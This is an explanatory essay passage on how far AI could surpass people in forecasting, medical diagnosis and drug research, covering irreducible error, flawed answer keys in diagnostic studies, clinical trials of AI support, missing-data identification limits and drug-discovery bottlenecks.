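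Neither comparison measures how accurate forecasts could become. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, the Pros score about 0.12, and a perfect score is 0. If every question had a true probability of 86% or 14%, even a perfect forecaster would score about 0.12 on average, and the Pros would have no room to improve. If better reasoning could separate those questions into near-certainties and close calls, the room to improve could be considerable. Similarly, the small gap between markets and simple models doesn't show that either is near the limit, since both may miss the same things.

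Alexander estimates the possible gains on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, a very strong team called Samotsvety 40 to 50, and perfect foresight about 100. He makes three different guesses about what the best possible AI would score.

| Assumption about the best possible AI | Score | Average confidence in the true outcome when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| It improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
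| It improves on them by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Humans are as far from perfect forecasting as from perfect chess, taken as a three-pawn handicap | 85 | 62% |

A rise from 50% to 54% in average confidence in the true outcome is more useful than it sounds. A well-calibrated forecaster would reach 54% by sorting evenly balanced questions into one group with a 64% chance and another with a 36% chance. Reaching 62% would require groups at about 75% and 25%. Many businesses and governments would pay for forecasts that separate questions this well.

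The estimates are weak. Alexander says some of the scores are rough calculations made with a lot of help from AI, and the gain in each row is an assumption based on analogy. The chess row is the least convincing. A three-pawn lead measures how much calculation people miss in a game with no irreducible error, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion in politics. The table is useful mainly because it shows that the ceiling on forecasting accuracy can be well above today's best forecasters and still leave most questions uncertain.

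Reeves also does not think forecasting is a good test of whether AI will be a normal technology. He thinks AI will eventually be far better than people at most things, with forecasting an exception. In his view, a plateau in forecasting would be no more reason to think superintelligence is unlikely to matter than an AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's game of pure luck. This is right to the extent that a low ceiling in forecasting is not evidence of one in mathematics, but it would still matter for any job that depends on predicting politics or markets.

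### Betting against the market

A prediction market's price is a demanding benchmark, because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. Forecasting firms therefore like to cite their trading profits. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a large prediction market, held $100,000 in June and had grown 6% by September. The Hindustan Times reported that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

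Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes and costs 50 cents, and an AI correctly puts the chance at 60%. Each contract it buys at that price has an expected profit of 10 cents. But the AI's purchases push up the price, and once it reaches 60 cents, buying more brings no expected profit. At that point the AI's forecast is no more accurate than the market's, even though the AI profited by forecasting better than the people who set the earlier price.

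If AI systems only match market prices in future, they may still be better than people, because AI traders may be setting those prices. ForecastBench could have this problem on market questions from platforms with trading. Comparing AI with people who haven't seen the price would avoid it.

Profits can also come from luck or speed. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes slightly fewer than sixteen doublings. Someone who staked everything on each of sixteen fair coin tosses would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning them all, so among very many traders, a few could get spectacular results by luck alone. The developer may well be skilled, but the total alone doesn't prove it. A trader who reacts to news a minute before everyone else can profit without being better at judging what will happen next year. FutureSearch bets only where its AI disagrees with the market, so its returns don't show how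 accurate the AI is on other questions.

### Questions that take years

The Cup covers four months, but many institutions need forecasts for several years ahead. More skilled forecasters do seem able to predict further ahead. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that human judgement is still better than AI for forecasts years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

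An AI that forecasts events five years ahead will be obsolete by the time anyone can check its answers. Developers can instead give a model only the information available at some past date and ask about events that have since happened. They can repeat this test as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a person, who would remember the answers. The test works only if the model's training data included nothing from after that date. There have also been far fewer independent elections and wars than the number of chess games an AI can generate by playing itself.

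Market prices are a less useful benchmark for events that are years away. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only 82 cents today, so its price will understate the probability unless the exchange pays interest.

Alexander thinks some long-range questions may have very little irreducible error. For example, someone who really understood AI and economics might know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on wars, laws and inventions before then, and small events now can affect all of these. Irreducible error seems at least as likely to grow as forecasts look further ahead, as it does in weather forecasting, though slow trends such as population ageing remain predictable for decades.

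Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something, which is harder still to predict. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

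A good conditional forecast may also not answer the question someone had in mind. If voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weakening, crashes will be more common after Democratic victories even if the party does nothing to cause them. To score a forecast of the party's own effect, we would need to know what would have happened if it had lost.

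## Medical diagnosis: when the answer key is a human judgement

Unlike an election forecaster, a doctor may never learn the right answer, because most coughs and backaches go away before anyone finds the cause. Researchers measuring diagnostic skill therefore have to choose what counts as the right answer. They can use other doctors' opinions or what happened to the patient, such as a biopsy result, a disease that appeared later, or death.

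The choice of answer key limits how accurate anyone can appear to be. Three radiologists might call a faint shadow on a chest scan harmless while an AI calls it cancer. If the radiologists' opinion is the answer key, the AI counts as wrong, and nobody can score higher than someone who always agrees with the panel. If the key is based on outcomes and a surgeon removes a cancer from that spot a year later, the AI counts as right and the panel as wrong.

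Outcomes are usually a better answer key, but still an imperfect one. A biopsy needle can miss the tumour, a pathologist has to interpret the sample, and a slow-growing cancer may not become apparent before the study ends. A patient's outcome also depends on treatment and luck, so a better diagnosis may make no visible difference.

### What a faulty key does to the scores

On a yes-or-no question, a system earns a point when it and the key are both right, and also when they are both wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If the system is right with probability *a*, the key is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors are independent, then

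expected score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If the answer key is wrong in 10% of cases, a system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. A doctor who makes exactly the same mistakes as the key scores 100%, despite being right only 90% of the time.

| | Right about the patient | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Very good system | 95% | 86% |
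| Doctor who shares all the key's errors | 90% | 100% |

The doctor is the worst of the three but gets the best score. The ranking goes wrong in this way when some of the people or systems being scored make the same errors as the key, and doctors who learned from the same textbooks as the panel probably make many of the same errors. Random errors in the key alone would shrink a 5-point lead in accuracy to a 4-point lead in score, but the better system would still come out ahead on average.

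### How often doctors disagree

A common measure of agreement between two readers is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, cite a kappa of about 0.4 between radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. If each radiologist reports pneumonia on half of the X-rays, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.4 means that they agree on 70%. Two equally accurate radiologists with independent errors would agree that often if each were right about 82% of the time. If they share some errors, their true accuracy could be lower, because they still agree when they make the same mistake.

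People also disagree with themselves. Sifar and Srivastava had 58 volunteers choose between safe payments and gambles, then repeat the choices one or two weeks later. The typical volunteer's two sets of choices had a kappa of only 0.25. Yet a standard model had reached 0.43 and 0.51 on data from an earlier prediction tournament. Sifar and Srivastava find it odd that a model could predict people better than their own earlier answers do, and they suspect that its designers overfitted it to the tournament data. On Sifar and Srivastava's own data, the model reached only 0.23.

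Overfitting may well explain much of the gap, but we should expect some gap even without it. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time, with random errors, will agree with her own earlier reading 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system that is always right will agree with either of her readings 80% of the time. The system matches her answers better than she does because its answers contain no random errors, while both of her readings do.

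### How an imitator can beat the people it learned from

If three radiologists are each right on 80% of scans and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of scans and exactly two are right on another 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of scans, and the majority of a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

A model trained on their labels can get the same benefit as a vote. Among many similar scans, about 80% of the labels are correct, so a model that predicts the most likely label will be right every time. This would work even with one radiologist's labels, if she had labelled enough scans and her errors were random.

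Averaging does not remove errors that everyone makes. Suppose all radiologists misread the same tenth of the scans, because the tumours in them look like healthy tissue, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. If their other errors are independent, the majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. A model trained on their labels will learn to call those tumours healthy.

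Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways a system that learns only from people can outperform them. The first is by removing random errors, and another is through specialisation. If a children's radiologist labels the children's scans and a chest specialist labels the chest scans, the system can combine their skills and beat either of them across the whole set. This works only if people mostly label what they know. In Cunningham's mathematical model, when everyone answers every question, the system probably learns the average of their beliefs and does worse than each expert in her own field.

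He calls a third mechanism interpolation. In a medical version of his example, three drugs affect blood pressure and their effects add up. One doctor has seen pressure fall by 30 points in patients on all three drugs and by 20 in patients on only the first and third, so she can work out that the second drug lowers it by 10. A colleague has seen the same 30-point fall in patients on all three and a fall of 18 in patients on only the first and second, so he can work out that the third drug lowers it by 12. Neither can tell what the first drug does alone, but a system that learns from both can calculate that it lowers pressure by 30 − 10 − 12 = 8 points.

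A system that starts with different assumptions, or priors, about which patterns are likely may also find one in the data that people have missed. Cunningham suggests that the wording of the question would then matter. A language model asked where Venus will be on a certain date might answer as an astronomer would, but if asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus, it might use a pattern that no astronomer knows. In 2023 he had no clear example of a language model outperforming people this way.

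The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to write better summaries than they do. In one experiment, raters preferred such a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, although Cunningham notes that the human writers may not have been trying to please the raters.

By his account, removing noise and combining specialists can make a system better than the average person and even the best individual. The system needs one of the other three mechanisms to beat whoever does best on each question. Better priors might correct some errors that all the labellers make, but it seems much safer to train on biopsies and later diagnoses where they exist.

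### Language models against doctors

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models on written cases and on the records of 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. For the real patients, two senior physicians read each complete record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. The o1 model and two other physicians saw only what the hospital had known at each of three stages, and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The same two senior physicians then graded the lists without knowing who had produced them. A list passed if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

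| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

This answer key is partly an outcome, since follow-up visits can reveal what a patient had, and partly the opinion of two people. The model beat the better physician by nine patients on arrival and three on admission, but two physicians can't represent the best in the profession. The version that *Science* published in April 2026 has similar results for 76 patients and, according to Medical Brief, a more modest title, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*.

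The written cases included 143 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a known final diagnosis. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, or something very close, in 78% of these cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. For a patient infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, the model received full marks although it listed anthrax first and the right answer third. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Thomas Buckley, one of the researchers, suggests that the model is close to optimal on these cases. Whether it is depends on how many of them a perfect reader could solve from the same text, which the score doesn't measure.

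The answer key for questions about treatment and next steps was based entirely on opinion. A panel of 25 physicians helped develop the marking scheme for five cases. The model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual reference sources. Such a large lead is hard to dismiss, but a plan better than the panel's could have lost marks for being different.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has to ask for each piece of information and order each test, as a doctor would. It solved 83.2% of 304 cases from the same journal, while doctors solved 36.1%, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the system solved 80.3% and doctors solved 46.8%. The doctors who worked on the journal cases were generalists with textbooks and internet access, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool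 that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Generalists would normally call a specialist about such a strange case, so the baseline is rather low. Another AI answered the system's questions from the existing record, which is easier than getting clear answers from a sick person.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference with live patients. Google's AMIE chatted with 100 patients before their urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's suggestions used the charts of the 98 patients who had attended to decide each one's diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 90% of them and put it first for 56%. Reviewers who didn't know which lists were AMIE's found no significant difference in quality between its lists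 and the treating doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

A test had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 of the patients. For the other 52, the answer key was a doctor's judgement, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group. Their illnesses may have been easier to diagnose, but the treating doctors had also received AMIE's list before the appointment. If a doctor copied a suggestion from it into the chart, the internists could later have taken it as the correct diagnosis, and AMIE would have been graded against its own suggestion.

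### Trials that followed the patients

Naming a difficult diagnosis also doesn't necessarily improve a patient's health. David Reich, a physician who did not work on the o1 study, says in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that outcomes in ordinary medicine are subtler and more varied. Measuring them usually takes a large randomised trial.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on the largest such trial in breast screening, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas, and only scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that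 doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish the reduction reported in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. It did show that the AI group was not worse by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had agreed to tolerate. This matters because AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

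Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose significantly, from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, with no increase in false alarms. But the published rates imply that screening found about 262 cancers without AI and 338 with it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. If the 76 extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11, so most of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and both kinds raise sensitivity. A trial that counted deaths would distinguish them, but it would take many more years.

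Reviewers' opinions and patients' outcomes diverged more clearly in a trial in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians in 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Epocrates reports that reviewers who didn't know which group a record came from judged the diagnoses more appropriate and the treatment plans sounder with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

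The reviewers may have rewarded things that don't help patients. It may also be that most patients would have recovered anyway and the trial, with 9,691 patients, was too small to detect a benefit to the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, it would have needed roughly 11,000 patients in each group, or more because each clinician treated many patients.

In an earlier study at the same chain of clinics, the measured benefit of AI support depended on the judge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who reviewed the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI support, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. A language model that grades another's advice may share its mistakes, like the doctor who gets full marks in the table above. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group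 said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Wrong answers in tests of AI

Answer keys have errors even in subjects with definite answers, which is why Epoch AI had to correct its FrontierMath problems. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 programmers to examine 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, which is built from real software bugs, and they flagged 61% for tests that might reject a correct repair. Some tests required the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI released 500 problems that had passed this review, but later found more faulty tests among them. A model can pass a faulty test if its training data included the original repair, so a very high score may reflect memory more than skill.

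People can settle a disputed answer in mathematics by checking the proof, and a disputed software fix by running the code, but settling a disputed diagnosis may require a test that nobody did at the time. Written medical exams have also become too easy for models. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that models now score close to 100% on multiple-choice questions, so researchers can no longer use them to measure progress.

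### Measuring skill beyond the judges

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, compares the problem with chess. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and this would have worked for decades, until programs began to play better than the graders. Nobody noticed a problem because chess programs play matches, and the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Manheim worries that in other fields we will mark a superhuman system down for answers that are better than ours. If an AI detects a cancer that no radiologist can see, the radiologists will mark its answer wrong, and somebody has to check the patient a year later to find out that the AI was right.

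Researchers can do this check without the wait by using old scans. Suppose radiologists cleared 10,000 scans several years ago, and the women's later health is on record. At the Swedish rate without AI, about 18 of the women will have developed cancer within two years. If an AI that has not seen these records flags 200 of the scans, we would expect fewer than one of the 18 to be among them by chance. If 6 are, the AI has almost certainly found something that the radiologists missed. The check requires complete records of the women's later health, but no expert opinion about the scans.

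Checking only the cases where an AI and a doctor disagree also saves effort, because when they give the same answer they get the same score, whatever the truth is. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and biopsies support the AI in 70 of these, it is right in 40 more cases than the doctor, a lead of 4 percentage points. This comparison takes 100 biopsies instead of 1,000, but it doesn't show how often they are both wrong on the same case.

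Consistency checks can reveal errors even when the correct diagnosis is unknown. A reader who gives different answers to the same scan on two occasions must be wrong at least once, so if this happens with 20% of scans, her average error rate is at least 10%. But consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, since a program that calls every scan healthy is perfectly consistent. Inconsistent systems can also be superhuman. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that a chess engine far stronger than any person sometimes gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. Consistency checks are therefore good for finding errors that human judges would miss, but they can't show that a system is better than people.

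The closest thing in medicine to a chess match is a randomised trial, which compares the results of giving different care to two groups of similar patients, so nobody has to know the right answer for any particular patient. Manheim's hardest case is an AI that recommends a treatment that doctors believe is harmful but is actually better than theirs. A trial could show that the treatment is better, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one, and old records would not help if no patient had ever received the treatment.

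## Medical research: limits set by missing knowledge

Old records can't show how well an untried treatment works, and much other medical knowledge also requires new experiments. A better reasoner could make other discoveries from data that researchers already have. How far AI can surpass medical researchers depends largely on how many open questions the existing data can answer.

### Answers already in the data

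Predicting the shapes of proteins turned out to be a question of this kind. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a shape largely determined by their order. Laboratories had been measuring these shapes for decades. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes a 2012 estimate that databases held 300 times as many structures as 25 years earlier. AlphaFold learned from measured structures how order relates to shape, and it can predict shapes that nobody has measured. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that it did this much better than people had managed in decades of careful physical modelling.

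No comparable database records what happens to patients when a drug blocks a particular protein, because nobody has tried most of the possible drugs. AlphaFold can help a chemist design a molecule that fits a protein, but the protein's shape alone doesn't show whether blocking it cures a disease.

To see the difference, suppose a model learned only from what people knew just before 1687, when Isaac Newton published his law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had already found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. The acceleration that keeps a planet in a circular orbit is proportional to its distance divided by the square of its year, so the model could work out that this acceleration is proportional to 1/distance². It could then check the law against the moon. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so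 it should fall 1/3,600 as far in the same time. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second, so the moon should fall 1.4 millimetres, which matches its orbit.

But the model could not have worked out the mass of the Earth. If every mass in the solar system were twice as large and the gravitational constant half as large, all the planets and moons would move exactly as they do now, so better telescopes would not have helped. Henry Cavendish made the calculation possible in 1798 by measuring the tiny pull between lead balls. A brilliant reasoner might have proposed his experiment a century earlier, but somebody would still have had to do it to find the Earth's mass.

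### What twenty missing patients can hide

Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 100 patients. She knows what happened to 80 of them, of whom 60 recovered, but the other 20 never came back. If none of the 20 recovered, the recovery rate is 60%, and if all of them did, it is 80%. In general, if *s* is the share of patients with known outcomes and *p* is the recovery rate among them, then

*ps* ≤ recovery rate ≤ *ps* + (1 − *s*).

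The range is as wide as the share of patients whose outcomes are missing. A larger study with the same share missing doesn't narrow it. With 100,000 patients, 80,000 known outcomes and 60,000 recoveries, the recovery rate still lies between 60% and 80%. Economists call this an identification problem.

The range narrows if the doctor finds some of the missing patients. If she traces ten of them and four have recovered, the rate for all 100 patients lies between 64% and 74%. If she can't trace any, she needs an assumption to narrow the range. The usual one is that data are missing at random, so that the missing patients are like the rest and the recovery rate is 75%. In this example, tracing ten patients would have ruled out that rate. A weaker assumption is that the recovery rate of the 20 missing patients is within 15 percentage points of the other patients' rate, which puts the rate for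 all 100 between 72% and 78%.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. They emphasise that stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. Their example is an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, one can conclude only that his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

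Comparing treatments always involves missing data, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Suppose 50 of 100 patients choose to take a drug and 30 of them recover, while 20 of the 50 who decline it recover. Between 30 and 80 patients would have recovered if all 100 had taken the drug, and between 20 and 70 if none had. So the drug's effect could be anything from 40 fewer recoveries to 60 more. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero.

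A randomised trial gets around this problem. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, and everyone does as instructed, the two groups differ only by luck, apart from the drug itself. The same results would then suggest that the drug leads to about 20 more recoveries per 100 patients. Dominitz and Manski point out that real trials are seldom this simple, because some patients don't take the drug and others drop out.

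### Whether machines can find better assumptions

No machine can narrow the range without an assumption or more data, because 60% and 80% are both consistent with everything the doctor knows. Dominitz and Manski also predict that current machine learning will not do better than people at finding credible assumptions. They regard intelligence as the ability to judge realistically which possibilities remain open, and they think faster calculation only makes a machine a better tool.

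Dominitz and Manski's main evidence is a review of how machine-learning researchers handle missing data. The published methods mostly delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with invented values, and usually assume that data are missing at random. Dominitz and Manski found none that used weaker assumptions to give a range. They also argue that recording more about each patient does not make the usual assumption safe. Patients may stop coming to a clinic because they feel well or because they are too ill to travel, and even detailed records of their earlier health may not show which.

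These are good criticisms of common methods, but they are weak evidence about what AI systems can do. The review covers techniques that people chose, and Dominitz and Manski did not ask any AI system to set a range for a real study. A language model can apply Dominitz and Manski's methods if asked. They also say that a credible assumption has to come from knowledge of the particular case, such as follow-up studies of people who didn't respond. A system that has read every study of why patients with a certain disease drop out might well justify a tighter range than a statistician who has read ten.

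The history of physics also suggests that some reasoners find much better assumptions than others. Newton went far beyond his evidence when he assumed that the same law of gravity applies to apples and moons, and later measurements supported this assumption to great accuracy.

Researchers could test the prediction by collecting studies in which someone later traced the missing patients, then asking AI systems and statisticians to give ranges based only on the original data. The better forecaster would give narrower ranges that still contained the true value as often as claimed. Dominitz and Manski cite no such test, and they allow that a new kind of AI might do better in ways they can't imagine.

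### Where a drug programme spends its time

Most of the data needed to develop a new drug do not exist when the work begins, and collecting them is slow. Amodei, who used to work in biology, writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals months or more, and experiments on people years or decades.

| Stage | Where better thinking helps | What takes time regardless |
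|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on | Connecting findings from genetics, cell biology and earlier failures | Growing cells and waiting for reactions |
| Designing the drug | Proposing molecules and predicting which will bind to the target | Making the molecules and testing them |
| Tests in animals | Choosing tests that predict what will happen in people | Waiting for the animals to respond |
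| Trials in people | Choosing the dose, the patients and the outcome to measure | Recruiting patients, treating them and following them up |
| Approval | Analysing and presenting the results clearly | Review by the regulator |

If thinking takes a share *f* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole programme = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Suppose a research programme lasts ten years and thinking takes 20% of that time. Making the thinking ten times faster shortens the programme to 8.2 years, an overall speed-up of 1.22. Making it instantaneous shortens the programme to eight years, a speed-up of 1.25. Once the thinking is ten times faster, further improvement can save at most another 0.2 years. This calculation uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science.

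The cost of AI work is also falling much faster than the length of trials. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year, which would make it about a million times lower after a decade. The formula suggests that this alone would do little to shorten the programme's eight years of waiting.

The formula assumes that AI leaves the other work unchanged, but a more effective drug can need a smaller trial. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so measuring their benefit takes a huge study. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises the recovery rate to 55%, a trial needs roughly 1,600 patients in each group. For a drug that raises it to 80%, about 40 are enough. Recruiting them would be much quicker, but it would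 not shorten a two-year follow-up.

AI can also help researchers skip steps. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that run tournaments between hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. These drugs have already been tested for safety in people, so their developers may not have to repeat every test.

### Fewer failures

The largest potential gain comes from starting fewer programmes that fail. Suppose a company always has ten programmes running, each takes ten years and one in ten succeeds. It gets one new drug per decade on average. If instant thinking shortens each programme to eight years, the average rises to 1.25. If better choice of candidates also doubles the success rate to one in five, the company gets 2.5 drugs per decade. Each programme still takes eight years, but the company produces more drugs with the same laboratories and patients. A success rate of one in ten can rise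 at most tenfold, which limits this gain.

Scannell and Bosley model how such choices go wrong. In their model, each candidate has a score on a laboratory test, such as how well it works in mice, and a true value, such as how well it would work in patients. The *predictive validity* of the test is the correlation between the two. At 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as perfect trials in people would, and at 0 it is useless. Researchers take forward only the candidates that score above a threshold, which they can set higher when they can test more candidates.

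A simplified example shows why predictive validity matters so much. Suppose test scores and true values both follow a bell curve, and a company picks the best-scoring of 10,000 compounds. On average, that compound's score is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected true value is this score multiplied by the correlation between scores and true values, so with a correlation of 0.4 it is 1.54. If the company tests a million compounds instead, the top score rises to about 4.86 and the expected true value to 1.94. If it keeps to 10,000 compounds but uses a slightly better test, with a correlation of 0.5, the expected true value is 1.93, about the same as from testing a hundred times as many compounds.

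Scannell and Bosley instead measured success by the share of chosen candidates that would work, and found the same pattern. In much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, and could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. When the correlation was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped.

The paper also covers several tests in a row. In its example, a tenth of the candidates are good, and each test has a threshold that the top tenth of all candidates would pass.

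| Correlation | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 4 | about 739 |

One very good test needs fewer candidates than three mediocre ones, and a larger share of the candidates it selects are good. After four tests with a correlation of 0.9, only 9% of the selected candidates are failures, compared with 52% after four tests with a correlation of 0.3. An extra test can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test and is only weakly related to how patients respond.

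Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug discovery had become so expensive. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Over part of that time, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. They hypothesize that researchers use up their best tests. When an animal model predicts human response well, it leads to good treatments, and companies then lose interest in the disease. The diseases that remain are those with poor models. A small fall in average predictive validity could then cancel huge gains in speed.

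This fits the history, but the correlations in the model are assumptions, and the real ones are hard to measure. To estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1, a company would need both laboratory scores and human results for a little over 200 drugs. Few diseases have had that many. An AI that designs a better test would therefore need the same scarce human data to show that the test is better.

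Computer predictions let researchers score molecules before making any. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery, a programme limited to making 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time without scoring and 73% of the time when it scored 20 molecules for each one tested. Scoring more molecules helped because the simulated scores were informative. Real programmes would gain less if their scores predicted effects in patients less accurately.

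### Designed proteins and a disputed enzyme

AI systems are already good at some of the early steps. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models worked with little human help after the first prompt. Over 20% of their designs bound to their targets, with rates from 90% for the easiest of the 15 targets to 0% for the hardest. Anthropic estimates that 10 to 15% is typical in the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, which also reports that two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

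One weakness of the comparison is that researchers had already studied most of these targets extensively, so the models may have learned from their published designs. The time saved is also modest. A laboratory needs 24 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success at a hit rate of 12%, and 14 designs at 20%. It can test either batch in parallel, so testing takes weeks in both cases. A protein that binds may still fail in animals or people.

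In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* made a larger claim. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and Anthropic wanted to see whether AI agents could find other odd patterns.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short repeats beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic acknowledges in The Indian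 Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that earlier studies had identified this enzyme, but thinks Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the unknown protein as parts of a larger system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding" and that he used Claude extensively while doing it. He also said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Those conversations may have given the model's agents a hint that other researchers lacked, but the overlap alone doesn't prove this. Amodei also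 said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. So even if the agents worked entirely independently, specialists had found much the same thing, and the agents' clearest advantage was speed.

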